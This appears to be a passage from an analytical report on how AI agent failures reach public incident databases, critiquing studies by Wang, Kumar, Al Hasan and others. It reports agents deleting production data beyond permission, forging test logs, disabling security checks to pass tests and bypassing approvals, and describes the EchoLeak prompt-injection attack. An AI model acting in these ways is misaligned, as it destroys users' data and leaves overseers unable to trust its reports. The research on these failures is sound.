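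The Replit agent confessed in response to a leading question. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" and the agent agreed. Wang and colleagues write that the agent "reported itself", but the sentence they quote repeats Lemkin's question almost word for word. A model inclined to agree with its user might have accepted a false accusation in the same way.

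The explanation is also incomplete. According to heise, the agent wrote that it ran the command because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. If the database was already empty, that command did not empty it. The agent may have misread a full database, or an earlier step may have wiped it. Masad's statement confirms that the agent deleted the data but does not establish the order of events.

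Agents can also report damage that never occurred. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (2026), Railway forum user danniel-porto complained that Railway's agent had reported erasing a volume and suggested looking for a backup. Railway's support bot replied that the user's screenshots marked both changes as discarded, so they had never taken effect. The bot is not an independent source, but anyone can check the label in the screenshots. If danniel-porto had posted the agent's message on X instead of asking for help, the case could easily have entered an incident database as another deletion.

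A confession that lists the rules an agent broke can also lead readers to classify the case as disobedience, although Crane himself blamed Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups for the PocketOS incident. Wang and colleagues guarded against this by basing their failure modes on observable evidence rather than inferred intentions, and their summary of the incident mentions the overly broad token.

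### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro outage

In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, in December 2025. According to GeekWire's summary, the story cited four unnamed people, who said that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

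Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It said the disruption affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also said that no customer had inquired about the disruption and that the same issue could have occurred with any developer tool or by hand.

The reply does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, so much of the dispute is about what counts as a cause. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same error but points out that no person did. AIID's editors would ask whether much the same outage would probably have happened without Kiro. The misconfigured access explains why the deletion succeeded, but not why Kiro chose to delete the environment. An engineer with the same access might have chosen a smaller repair. Both the agent and the permissions therefore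 seem likely to have contributed, although the account of Kiro's choice comes only from the unnamed sources.

The permissions were part of the problem. The Decoder, citing the newspaper, reports that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for such access.

Amazon and the *Financial Times* also disagreed about the number of outages. The newspaper had reported a second incident, and Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere within Amazon. If so, there was a second incident, but the newspaper was wrong about where it happened.

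Later records omit most of this uncertainty. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in its monitor with an AI-generated summary, refers to at least two AWS outages. It notes that Amazon blamed user error but calls the agent's actions "central to the events". It also describes Kiro's changes as unauthorized, which is hard to reconcile with the sources' statement that engineers had allowed them. Wang and colleagues leave out Amazon's denial. Both accounts rely on the same newspaper story, so they do not independently confirm each other.

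Amazon had an interest in its version of events because it sells Kiro to customers. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* also reports that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80 per cent weekly use. The unnamed employees may have had motives too, since many engineers preferred rival tools, according to Gizmodo.

Engineers at Amazon presumably noticed the outage quickly, but the public heard about it two months later. If no customer complained, the story probably depended on employees willing to talk. According to GeekWire, the newspaper's original story already included Amazon's claim that user error was to blame, but Amazon published its own account only afterwards. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, describes a second rebuttal that Amazon issued in March, this time about outages on its shopping site. In it, Amazon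 said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that AI had not caused it.

### What the late discoveries leave out

| Case | Discovery channel | Silent period | Evidence tying the harm to the agent | Who published, and the interests at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The user, returning to his project | Probably the gap between two sessions | Chief executive's confirmation; the agent's own text | Lemkin had losses to recover and an audience; Replit had customers to lose |
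| PocketOS | The founder | Under 10 minutes | The delete command, which Railway confirmed | Crane had customers to answer to and a possible legal claim; Railway had a reputation to defend and tools to sell |
| Operator | A card alert | A few minutes | The card charge; OpenAI's admission | Fowler gained a story; OpenAI had a new product to protect |
| Lovable app | An outside entrepreneur | Unknown | The backwards check in an app built on Lovable | Khan could gain recognition; Lovable had a reputation to lose |
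| Copilot cache | Not identified by Wang and colleagues | Began when each owner withdrew a repository; length not given | Copilot's own answers | Original publisher not identified; Microsoft had customers' trust to lose |
| Deloitte (low autonomy) | An academic outside the firm | Lasted until after publication; length not given | False references; reported use of GPT-4o | Original publisher not identified; Deloitte had a client and its credibility to lose |
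| Kiro | Probably Amazon's engineers | Probably short inside Amazon; about two months before the public knew | Unnamed employees' account; Amazon disputes the cause | The *Financial Times* gained a widely cited story; Amazon had a product to protect |

In the first three cases, the person who suffered the loss noticed it and told the story. Khan and the academic who read Deloitte's report had lost nothing themselves, but they could find the errors because the app and the report were public. Copilot's answers were also available to people outside the affected companies. The errors were easy to confirm too, by checking whether a page opened without a login or whether a cited article existed. The altered sales spreadsheet, however, sits on a company's own server, and a stranger who obtained a copy could not pick out the four wrong figures without the originals.

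Commercial interest also affects which silent failures outsiders look for. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) describes how the security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other assets built with tools from Lovable, Replit and two other companies. About 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data. The firm came across them during research for its customers on employees' unauthorized use of AI, so it had a commercial reason to publicize the finding. Axios independently verified several of the exposed apps. Some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting, so the code an agent wrote may not have been at fault.

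Exposed data is likely to be better documented than rule-breaking such as an agent splitting a refund payment to avoid approval, even though neither is obvious when it happens. A security firm can check thousands of web pages for exposed data, but it can't do the same with companies' refund systems.

These seven cases are also famous, which makes them a poor guide to how long failures usually go unnoticed. A company may not notice for months that a file it rarely uses has been deleted, and a leak can come to light within an hour if the wrong person receives an email.

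A more basic limit is that any collection of such stories, however large, includes only the silent failures that somebody eventually noticed. Even developers who search their own logs can only report the failures they find. Suppose agents introduce 100 silent errors on the same day, and people discover 40 of them after one month and 10 after six months. The known errors went unnoticed for an average of two months. That average would be the same if 5,000 errors remained undiscovered instead of 50.

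## Failure categories coded from public incident databases

Of the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues coded, 152 were undetected failures, which is enough to show that public records contain more than deleted databases and unwanted purchases. It is harder to say how well those cases represent the errors that people fail to notice, and that depends on how Wang and colleagues found and coded them.

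### How 3,754 records became 12 failure modes

Wang and colleagues began with all 3,754 records in AIAAIC and AIID. They used both databases because few incidents with "agent" in the title appeared in both. They extracted product names from AIAAIC's records, checked more than 400 of the names by hand, and retrieved the incidents involving the 98 products that met their definition of an agent. They also retrieved incidents that the databases had tagged as "agentic" and incidents with "agent" or "bot" in the title. This gave them 979 records, or 950 after removing duplicates.

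The search works better for famous products than for obscure ones. If a logistics company builds its own agent and the press calls it "the company's software", only an editor's tag would bring the incident into the collection.

Wang and colleagues then read the sources behind all 950 candidates and excluded 255. Of these, 135 involved no deployed agent, 52 involved an agent that had caused no actual failure or harm, and 68 involved harm that arose outside the agent's interactions with the people around it, for example in a company's handling of personal data. Excluding these last cases is reasonable for a study of interaction, but it removes a type of harm that the affected people often cannot see.

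Two of the researchers randomly sampled 200 of the remaining incidents and wrote a short description of what had failed in each. They assigned each description to one of three stages, adapted from older guidelines on human-AI interaction: while the agent is working, after something has gone wrong, and over long use. Within each stage, they grouped similar descriptions into candidate failure modes. The full team then merged, split and redefined the modes, and the two researchers recoded the 200 incidents after every revision.

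They also coded autonomy as low or high. In a low-autonomy incident, the user was involved in each contribution the agent made. In a high-autonomy incident, the agent took the lead, and the user only delegated the task, approved proposals or watched.

| Failure mode | Meaning | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Total | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | People do not know they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 | 25 | 88 | 0.93 |
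| Unclear provenance | People cannot tell where information came from or who checked it | 184 | 40 | 224 | 0.92 |
| Limited visibility | Users cannot see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 19 | 19 | 38 | 0.85 |
| Insufficient control | Users cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 45 | 36 | 81 | 0.85 |
| Boundary violation | The agent goes beyond what the user thought they had delegated | 170 | 91 | 261 | 0.89 |
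| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 114 | 38 | 152 | 0.80 |
| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but there is no real chance to stop it | 6 | 54 | 60 | 0.91 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent or bring in a person does not work | 25 | 17 | 42 | 0.91 |
| No effective repair | People cannot undo or correct the result, or get redress | 22 | 20 | 42 | 0.79 |
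| Accumulated behavioral drift | The agent's behavior moves away from its role over repeated use | 43 | 13 | 56 | 0.74 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | Permission given for one purpose spreads to others | 16 | 28 | 44 | 0.89 |
| Unhealthy dependency | People come to rely on the agent for support, judgment or tasks they once managed | 49 | 5 | 54 | 0.81 |

The coders assigned every mode that the sources supported, so the totals add up to 1,142, or about 1.6 modes per incident, and the rows are not shares of a whole. For example, an incident in which an agent exceeds its task, acts too fast to stop and destroys the backups could appear in three rows.

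The last column gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce. If pₒ is the share of incidents on which they agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The two researchers independently coded 139 incidents and reached a kappa of 0.95 on autonomy. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. In an earlier check on 50 candidates, they reached 0.85 on which incidents to include.

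"Failure goes undetected" has one of the lower kappa scores, at 0.80. If the mode was as common among the 139 incidents as in the whole collection, at 22 per cent, two coders assigning it at random at that rate would agree on 66 per cent of incidents. A kappa of 0.80 would then mean that the actual coders agreed on about 93 per cent and disagreed on nine or ten incidents. That is good agreement overall, but the disagreements matter for a mode that would apply to only about 30 of the incidents. The coders settled their differences by discussion and then divided the other 556 incidents between them, so only one person coded each of those.

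### What the undetected failures have in common

The category "failure goes undetected" is defined by timing. It covers errors caught an hour after they do damage as well as errors that last for years, and every recorded case was eventually discovered. The category therefore overlaps with silent harm but is not identical to it.

Silent harms also appear under other modes. Under "limited visibility", Wang and colleagues list a case in which an Alexa speaker recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. The couple found out only because the employee told them. Under "unclear agent role", they include a bot that posted on Reddit for about a week, collecting upvotes from readers who took it for a person, before an engineer identified it.

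Of the 152 undetected failures, 114 are low-autonomy cases, in which the system had usually delivered something that contained an error but looked correct. The paper's main example is Deloitte's report to the Australian government, which outsiders could check because it was public.

Only 38 of the undetected failures involved high autonomy, compared with 54 high-autonomy incidents in which people could see the failure but had no time to stop it. It is tempting to conclude that independent agents tend to fail suddenly rather than quietly. But if a visible failure has probability pᵥ of entering the databases and an undetected one has probability pᵤ, the estimated true totals are 54/pᵥ and 38/pᵤ. Undetected failures are the more common kind whenever

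pᵥ / pᵤ > 54 / 38 ≈ 1.42

If visible failures were 1.5 times as likely to be recorded as undetected ones, undetected failures would be more common. If visible failures were 100 times as likely to be recorded, there would be about 70 undetected failures for every visible one. The true ratio of these recording rates is unknown and could be below 1.42, in which case visible failures would be more common. For example, invented references in a government report may well attract more coverage than an outage that a company fixes in ten minutes and never mentions. The two counts may also overlap, because coders could assign both modes to the same incident.

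The comparison between autonomy levels has the same problem. Undetected failures make up 25 per cent of the low-autonomy incidents and 16 per cent of the high-autonomy ones, while "no timely intervention" rises from 1 per cent to 22 per cent. These figures could mean that more autonomous agents fail faster and more visibly, or that their quiet errors end up in private files where outsiders cannot find them.

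Wang and colleagues add that their incidents span 2016 to 2026 and that the high-autonomy ones are mostly recent. They accept that the differences may partly reflect newer products, different uses and changes in what journalists chose to report.

### How far the saturation test reaches

Wang and colleagues sampled 280 of the 2,775 records that the three search routes had left unexamined. They concluded that their taxonomy was saturated because all 23 relevant incidents in the sample fitted the existing modes.

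The sample suggests that the search missed about 228 relevant incidents, or 8.2 per cent of the unexamined records (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 150 to 330 incidents). The 695 incidents would then be about three-quarters of the relevant ones in the two databases. The missed incidents may differ from the 695 because they lack a listed product name, an "agentic" tag or an obvious title.

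A sample of 23 incidents is unlikely to omit a common failure mode, but it could omit a rare one. A mode that accounted for 5 per cent of the missed incidents, or about 11 of them, would have a 31 per cent chance of not appearing in the sample (0.95²³ ≈ 0.31).

The test is also easier to pass because the modes are broad. "Failure goes undetected" would cover the altered sales spreadsheet, a mistranslated contract, or a wrong dose copied into a patient's file. New problems can therefore appear without adding a new mode. If the researchers had sorted undetected failures by what went wrong and how somebody could have caught it, they might have needed many more records before they stopped finding new categories.

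At one stage, Wang and colleagues had a separate category for incidents in which users could not tell what an agent could access or do. They merged it into "boundary violation", which also includes an agent that bought eggs when the user had only asked for prices. The merger makes sense for their purpose, since in both cases the agent went beyond what the user thought they had delegated. But the merged category combines incidents that users notice, such as an unrequested grocery delivery, with ones they may never notice, such as an assistant having access to their location.

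The test supports only the conclusion that the 12 modes cover nearly all of what the two databases contain at this level of detail. It cannot detect harms that neither database recorded.

### What incident records omit

Wang and colleagues report that neither database has a field for approval steps or reversibility, and that neither shows how much autonomy an agent had, how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm, or who bore the consequences. Kumar and colleagues partly disagree, saying that AIID has optional fields for autonomy. But editors may leave these fields empty, which limits their use for comparing incidents.

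Wang and colleagues wanted to code approval requirements, background work and the range of actions open to an agent, but they had to simplify because reports seldom described these consistently. Their high-autonomy band therefore combines users who approved a plan before the agent started with users who saw only a summary afterwards. This difference matters for silent errors because the users who approved a plan had a chance to catch a bad one.

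The fields that Wang and colleagues want incident databases to add do not include how someone discovered the failure or how long that took. Even with all of those fields, readers could not tell errors that went undetected for an hour from those that went undetected for a year.

The paper warns in its limitations section that the public record may over-represent "severe outcomes, consumer products, and English-language journalism", and that it rarely includes failures that organizations catch internally or that nobody notices. The absence of internally caught failures is a serious loss, because a company that catches an error through its own checks knows what the error looked like and which check worked.

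Wang and colleagues also warn designers against treating a long uneventful run as a safeguard. They argue that people stop supervising a system that seems to work, and that permissions outlast the reasons for granting them. Silent errors are another reason for caution, because a year without reported problems may only mean that nobody looked for them.

### Slow harms in a study of incidents involving children

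*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) codes 1,331 public incidents in which AI harmed or might have harmed children. Most of the incidents involve systems other than agents, such as apps that generate fake nude images, recommendation algorithms and a school weapons detector that mistook a bag of chips for a gun. The study is useful here because it draws on the same kind of record but builds its categories differently.

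About 86 per cent of the incidents (1,143) came from the OECD's monitor, with 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. Two people coded each incident independently and then settled their differences. They could assign each incident one category of individual harm, one category of societal harm and one main failure mode. For 112 incidents, the reports did not support any category of individual harm, and two of these have no societal harm category either. On a sample of 150 incidents, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes. Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failure modes as provisional for that reason.

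The largest category of individual harm, with 475 incidents, concerns children's dignity and how AI represents them. It includes 316 cases of sexualization and 131 of sexual exploitation. Psychological harm follows with 409 incidents. Jiao and colleagues caution against reading this as evidence that sexualization outweighs growing dependence or subtle persuasion. They argue that reporting favors "acute, legally actionable, and media-legible events", whereas slow harms build up in private and rarely produce an event to report. They also point out that every incident came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform rather than from a child's own account.

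Some slow harms do appear in the data. Addiction and compulsive use is the largest type of psychological harm in the study, with 79 incidents, and Wang and colleagues count 54 incidents of unhealthy dependency. But a slow harm may become public only because it ends in a sudden one. Both studies include the case of a 14-year-old boy who became attached to a Character.AI chatbot over several months and died by suicide. If he had instead lost sleep, friends and interest in school, a newspaper would have been much less likely to report his case.

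The two studies also classify his death differently. Wang and colleagues use it as an example of dependency. Jiao and colleagues, who allow only one individual harm per incident, code it as loss of life and record the dependency under the failure mode. A count of psychological harms in their data would miss this case, even though the case is in the database and the coders understood it.

Jiao and colleagues took their main harm categories from earlier taxonomies before coding, then added types specific to children. This keeps categories with no cases on the list, which is an advantage over building every category from the incidents. Their codebook has many such empty types, including desensitization, stigmatization and impersonation. Wang and colleagues built each failure mode from a group of incidents, so none could be empty.

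A category may be empty because the harm is rare or because coders recorded it under another category, so an empty category does not prove that reporters missed a harm. "Anxiety / distress" has no incidents, but "emotional distress" has 36 and its definition mentions anxiety. Desensitization is more likely to be a harm that reporting misses, because a child who gradually stops reacting to violent material does so without a single event to report.

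Despite their caution, Jiao and colleagues sometimes claim more than their data support. They conclude that AI's harm to children is "overwhelmingly sociotechnical", meaning that it comes mostly from how people deploy, govern and misuse systems rather than from faults in the models. Of the 1,331 incidents, 779 fall under deployment and governance, 297 under misuse, 196 under technical failure and 59 under privacy and data handling. But the reports would also contain few privacy cases if leaks were common and families rarely learned of them. The conclusion describes the reported incidents and may be right about harm in general, but these counts cannot establish the latter.

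### Other agent taxonomies and the reports behind them

The two databases rely heavily on the press, so a taxonomy that draws on another source is a useful comparison. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) used complaints that developers posted on GitHub about 13 AI coding systems. They collected 16,586 posts, had three language models vote on which ones described safety failures, and read the 789 that remained. They confirmed 547 failures and combined them with 185 research papers to list 33 types of risk.

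These complaints can be published without a journalist or database editor, so they can include smaller and less noticeable failures. Al Hasan and Biswas found 86 cases in which an agent claimed without evidence to have done something and 53 in which it forged supporting evidence, such as a test log. A developer can discover this by comparing the claim with the code. In another case, an agent set up an expensive cloud database for a small project, and the developer learned of it six months later from a $2,400 bill.

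The list has 134 destructive operations and only 10 cases of data corruption. An incident is listed only if a developer notices a problem, blames the agent and decides to post about it, and lost code is much easier to notice than wrong data. The definition of data corruption widens the gap, because Al Hasan and Biswas limit it to damage to data that breaks the application without deleting anything. Four altered figures in a sales spreadsheet would not break the application, so on a strict reading they would not count even if somebody reported them.

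Their severity scale raises a similar problem. It runs from 1 to 5, and level 5 is for immediate and irreversible harm. "Silent degradation" is level 3, and the example given is an agent that disables security code to get past failing tests. Disabled security code could do far more damage than a deletion if an intruder found it before the developers did, but the scale rates it by its apparent severity at the time. The rule is not entirely consistent, since the $2,400 bill receives a 5 even though it built up unnoticed for half a year. Al Hasan and Biswas rate 326 of the 547 failures as high or critical on this scale. That figure depends on which failures developers thought worth reporting as well as on how the coders judged their severity.

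The research papers filled some gaps in the complaints. No complaint concerned an agent adding an outdated or insecure library to a project, but that risk is on the list because one paper covered it. Invented software packages appear in six papers but only one complaint. Al Hasan and Biswas cite one of those papers, by Spracklen and colleagues, who tested 16 models on 576,000 code samples and found more than 205,000 different invented package names. An agent that tries to install a package that does not exist will often get an error and try something else, which may be why so few developers complained. The number of complaints may therefore be a fair measure of how much the mistake annoys developers but a poor measure of how often models make it.

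None of the papers covered destructive operations or agents bypassing access controls, which together received more than 200 labels in the complaints. Al Hasan and Biswas are right that researchers had neglected these failures. But they overstate their finding when they call the top three types in their data the "most frequent real-world agentic failures", because posts on issue trackers show only which failures developers reported most often.

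In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) searched the web for AI agent incidents and checked each one against the most detailed source available. Of 253 incidents, they confirmed 168 as originally recorded and 76 after correcting a detail such as a date or model name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and sources contradicted the other two. In one of those two, an AI agent had reportedly deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, according to a headline, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

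The study kept 199 incidents and sorted them into 38 classes by where the agent was working and why its action caused harm. It also separated the incidents by type of evidence, which makes the effect of reporting unusually easy to see. In 72 incidents, people suffered harm in ordinary use, and in 89, researchers demonstrated an attack on a product. The remaining 38 incidents came from companies' own evaluations and from reports on attack campaigns.

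The demonstrations and the incidents in ordinary use differ in both cause and harm. Of the 89 demonstrations, 76 used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email. Only two of the 72 incidents in ordinary use involved prompt injection, and 62 had no attacker. The most common harm in ordinary use was data loss, which occurred in 32 incidents, while data was disclosed in 10. Of the 76 prompt-injection demonstrations, 44 disclosed data.

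Prompt injection rarely appears in documented losses. Criminals may seldom use it because easier methods work, or they may use it without the victims noticing, since stealing a customer list by copying it leaves the original in place. A researcher who demonstrates the attack knows that it worked because she has the data. Both explanations may be partly true, and the counts do not show how much each contributes. A list of failure categories based only on documented losses would have almost no reason to include prompt injection, and one based only on demonstrations would hardly mention accidents such as an agent deleting the wrong folder.

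Wang, Alam and colleagues also tested the reported causes by rebuilding 96 of the incidents offline, in 108 versions. All but two versions had at least one control that left out the hazard blamed in the report. Five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18 to 33 per cent of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1 per cent of those without it. This is much better evidence than a news story provides that these failures are real and that the reports identified a genuine cause. The 18 to 33 per cent range is not a rate for everyday use, because the researchers had placed a hazard in every one of those sessions. Because they worked from reports, they also could not rebuild failures that nobody had noticed.

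## A registry that records how each agent failure came to light

In September 2026, Kumar and colleagues analyzed 487 records from the Agent Incident Registry, a public catalog of agent failures and vulnerabilities. Each record has one label for its disclosure route, meaning how the event became public, and another for realized harm. Readers can use both labels to check how much a total reflects who publishes reports rather than how agents behave.

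### How an event becomes a record

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 source channels, including incident databases, security advisories, researchers' write-ups, threat-intelligence reports, press coverage and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, since one vulnerability may appear in an advisory, a blog post and several news stories. This left the 487 records, which cover events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. Most concern generative systems, such as agents built on language models, but 44 involve physical machines that act autonomously. The registry leaves out deepfakes and software that only scores or ranks people, so it would not include the credit-scoring model that penalizes certain postcodes.

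Every record needs a retrievable source and an exact quotation from it that supports the event. The curators rated 457 records as high confidence and 30, which rest on secondary reports, as medium confidence. They quarantined another 52 leads because they could not retrieve a supporting source, and excluded them from all the statistics.

The Agent Incident Registry describes its records as "verified" on its home page, which is a slight overstatement. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a quotation proves only that a source made a claim. For example, a sentence from the *Financial Times* could be enough to admit the Kiro outage to the registry, although Amazon disputes the cause.

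The registry's labels have been checked less than those of Wang and colleagues, who had two people code a sample separately. One curator made or settled the initial labels, and a second person who could see them then reviewed all 487 records. A reviewer who can see a label may accept it in a borderline case, so Kumar and colleagues rightly report no agreement statistics. They did test one difficult judgment, whether the agent itself acted or played some other part, such as giving advice that a person followed. Of the 380 records in which they decided that the agent acted, 33 per cent are labelled as realized harm. When they reassigned every debatable case in whichever direction moved that share most, it ranged from 27 to 42 per cent. They report no similar test for the realized-harm label.

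All five authors also have a commercial interest, because they work for Anaconda, a software company that sells agent-security products. Anaconda (2026) announced in August that it had bought Enkrypt AI, a security firm whose chief executive, Sahil Agarwal, is one of the five. Kumar and colleagues declare the conflict. A security seller gains if attacks on agents look common and damaging, but the registry's strict rule on realized harm works against that interest, because it classes nearly all researchers' attacks as harmless so far. The interest could have had more effect on where they looked, since many of their channels carry security findings and few would carry a bookkeeping error.

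### Realized harm by disclosure route

| Disclosure route | Meaning | Records | Realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | Someone observed a real attack or an attempt at one | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure | Something went wrong without an adversary triggering it | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure | Someone reported a weakness in a released product | 199 | 2 | 1% |
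| Research demonstration | Researchers showed that a failure was possible | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All routes | | 487 | 184 | 38% |

It would be easy to read the bottom row as a 38 per cent risk of harm from using agents. But the figure is an average over the four routes. If route k supplies a share wₖ of the records, and a share hₖ of its records involve realized harm, then

overall share = Σₖ wₖhₖ = (0.226 × 0.836) + (0.189 × 0.946) + (0.409 × 0.010) + (0.177 × 0.035) ≈ 0.38

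The values of h are either above 80 per cent or below 4 per cent, so the overall share of records involving harm depends mainly on how many records come through each route. This share could change even if the agents and their victims stayed the same. If security researchers had reported twice as many product weaknesses, with the same 1 per cent involving harm, it would fall to 27 per cent. If researchers had published nothing through either of their routes, it would be 89 per cent.

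The share can also change from year to year for this reason, and Kumar and colleagues warn against interpreting these changes as a trend in risk. The registry does not measure exposure, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm from it.

Only five of the 92 safety failure records lack realized harm, probably because people have little reason to write about a mistake that causes none. The 95 per cent figure does not mean that agents' mistakes nearly always hurt someone.

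### How one publisher can move the total

Kumar and colleagues base their claims about what agents do only on the 336 records in the collection in which a generative system itself acted. Of these, 81 (24 per cent) involve realized harm.

That figure is sensitive to a few prolific publishers. The largest source is embracethered.com, the site of Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher. It supplies 75 of the 336 records, none with realized harm, and excluding it raises the share to 31 per cent. The ten largest sources together supply 170 records, of which 14 involve realized harm. Of the remaining 166 records, 67 involve realized harm, or 40 per cent.

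One person can produce many of the records in a database. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* (2025) describes how Rehberger published a report a day in August 2025 on flaws in different AI tools, including ChatGPT, Cursor and Claude Code. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026) puts the project's total at over two dozen previously unknown vulnerabilities. If 24 of them became separate records in the group of 336, leaving them out would raise the share with realized harm from 24 to 26 per cent.

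The 40 per cent figure is no more accurate than the 24 per cent figure. Rehberger's findings are as relevant as anyone else's, and removing the ten does not make the remaining sources more representative of agents in general. Removing the newspapers instead would probably lower the share.

A standard 95 per cent confidence interval, which treats the 336 records as independent, runs from 20 to 29 per cent. Kumar and colleagues also calculated a range that allows for the possibility that records from the same website may resemble each other. They drew whole websites at random, with replacement, recalculated the share, and repeated this 10,000 times. The resulting range is 15 to 38 per cent, about as wide as 50 independent records would give. Neither range accounts for harm that nobody disclosed, because both are based only on the public reports they collected.

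### Why harm appears to rise with autonomy

The registry has four levels of autonomy. An assistant responds within an exchange that the user started. An approval-gated copilot asks before taking an important step. A semi-autonomous agent takes such steps by itself within an assigned task, and a fully autonomous agent keeps running without anyone approving its actions. Among the 336 records, harm was realized in 8 per cent of those at the two lower levels, 24 per cent at the third and 54 per cent at the highest.

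This looks like evidence that autonomy is dangerous, and it may well be dangerous, but the routes differ too.

| Autonomy | Records | Attacks in the wild and safety failures | Realized harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) |
| Approval-gated | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 52 (31%) | 40 (24%) |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 33 (56%) | 32 (54%) |

The last two columns rise together. Researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, which seldom involve a victim, supply 76 of the 83 records about assistants but only 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous agents. Among safety failures alone, the share of records involving realized harm does not rise with autonomy. All four assistant records involve realized harm, as do 16 of the 17 semi-autonomous records and 13 of the 16 fully autonomous ones.

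Kumar and colleagues also calculated what the shares would be if every level had the same mix of routes. Using all 487 records, they got 42, 41, 34 and 45 per cent, from the lowest level to the highest. The steep rise disappears, although some of these estimates rest on one or two records.

This adjustment does not rule out autonomy as a cause of accidents. If autonomous agents cause more accidents, more of their records will be safety failures, and giving every level of autonomy the same mix of routes removes the difference researchers want to find. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare agents with different amounts of autonomy on similar work and count successful runs as well as failures.

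The labels add another difficulty, because the curators code the most independent action an agent took in the event, whatever its maker advertises. An agent that should have asked for approval but acted without it might therefore count as semi-autonomous because of that failure. The approval-gated group would then lose some of the cases in which approval failed, making those products look safer than they are.

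### EchoLeak and the missing victim

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security firm Aim Security, found EchoLeak, a flaw that let a crafted email make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out private data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack. An attacker sends an employee an email with instructions for Copilot hidden in ordinary business language. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot may retrieve the email along with the company's own files, follow the instructions, and send confidential details to the attacker. The employee does not have to click on anything and would notice at most what looks like a broken link or image.

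Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw privately, Microsoft fixed it in May, and the public heard about it on 11 June. Dark Reading's *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'* (2025) reports no known cases of customers being compromised and says Microsoft thanked Aim Labs for reporting the flaw before it affected customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit in their subtitle, but their timeline also reports no criminal use. Kumar and colleagues therefore code it as demonstrated rather than realized.

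That is the right decision on the evidence, but the evidence would probably look much the same if a few thefts had occurred. The flaw stayed open for about four months after Aim Labs found it, and more than 10,000 businesses had connected Copilot to their work by mid-2024. A company that lost data this way would have had only a broken image to report, whereas a deletion such as Replit's is evident from the missing data. Microsoft may have searched its own records for signs of an attack, but its statement quoted in Dark Reading does not mention a search.

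In another Copilot case, Kumar and colleagues coded the exposure of private code repositories as realized harm, although they cite no misuse of the material. Exposure of other people's data can therefore count as realized harm, even when researchers found it. This is a sensible rule, but the label depends partly on whose data a demonstration happens to reveal, and it does not show how many people were at risk.

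The OECD's monitor has treated similar demonstrations as actual harm. In June 2026 the security firm Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, another flaw that allowed data theft through Copilot. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes the attack as a proof of concept and reports that Microsoft said it had no evidence of malicious use. Yet the AI-generated explanation in OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) treats the flaw as already exploited when Microsoft patched it, and concludes that "the harm was realized". An earlier entry, OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024), covers a flaw that Rehberger and others identified. It labels the flaw a "realized" attack, although its own summary refers only to privacy violations that could follow.

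These two entries do not show how often the monitor makes this mistake, but it could change a total substantially. If Kumar and colleagues had counted all 285 researcher disclosures and demonstrations as realized harm, its overall share would have been 95 per cent instead of 38. Anyone comparing privacy harm across databases needs to know which rule each one applied, since the same leak may count as a theft in one and a warning in another.

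### What the evidence rule excludes

The Agent Incident Registry's contributor form, *Submit an incident*, asks for a source such as a vendor's advisory, a researcher's write-up, a court filing or a news report. This evidence rule keeps out rumors, but also well-documented harm that nobody has published.

Suppose the manager with the altered sales spreadsheet finds an old copy in the spring, compares the two files, and uses the company's logs to trace the four wrong figures to the agent. She would have better evidence than many news stories offer, but all of it would be on the company's servers. Unless someone published an account, the curators would have nothing to retrieve and would quarantine her report. Most silent errors would never be submitted, because nobody would know about them. The number of quarantined leads, 52, therefore doesn't show how much silent harm the registry is missing.

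Dropping the rule would not help much, since the registry would gain unsupported stories but still miss the errors that nobody had noticed. The Agent Incident Registry warns of the consequence on its website: "Counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked."

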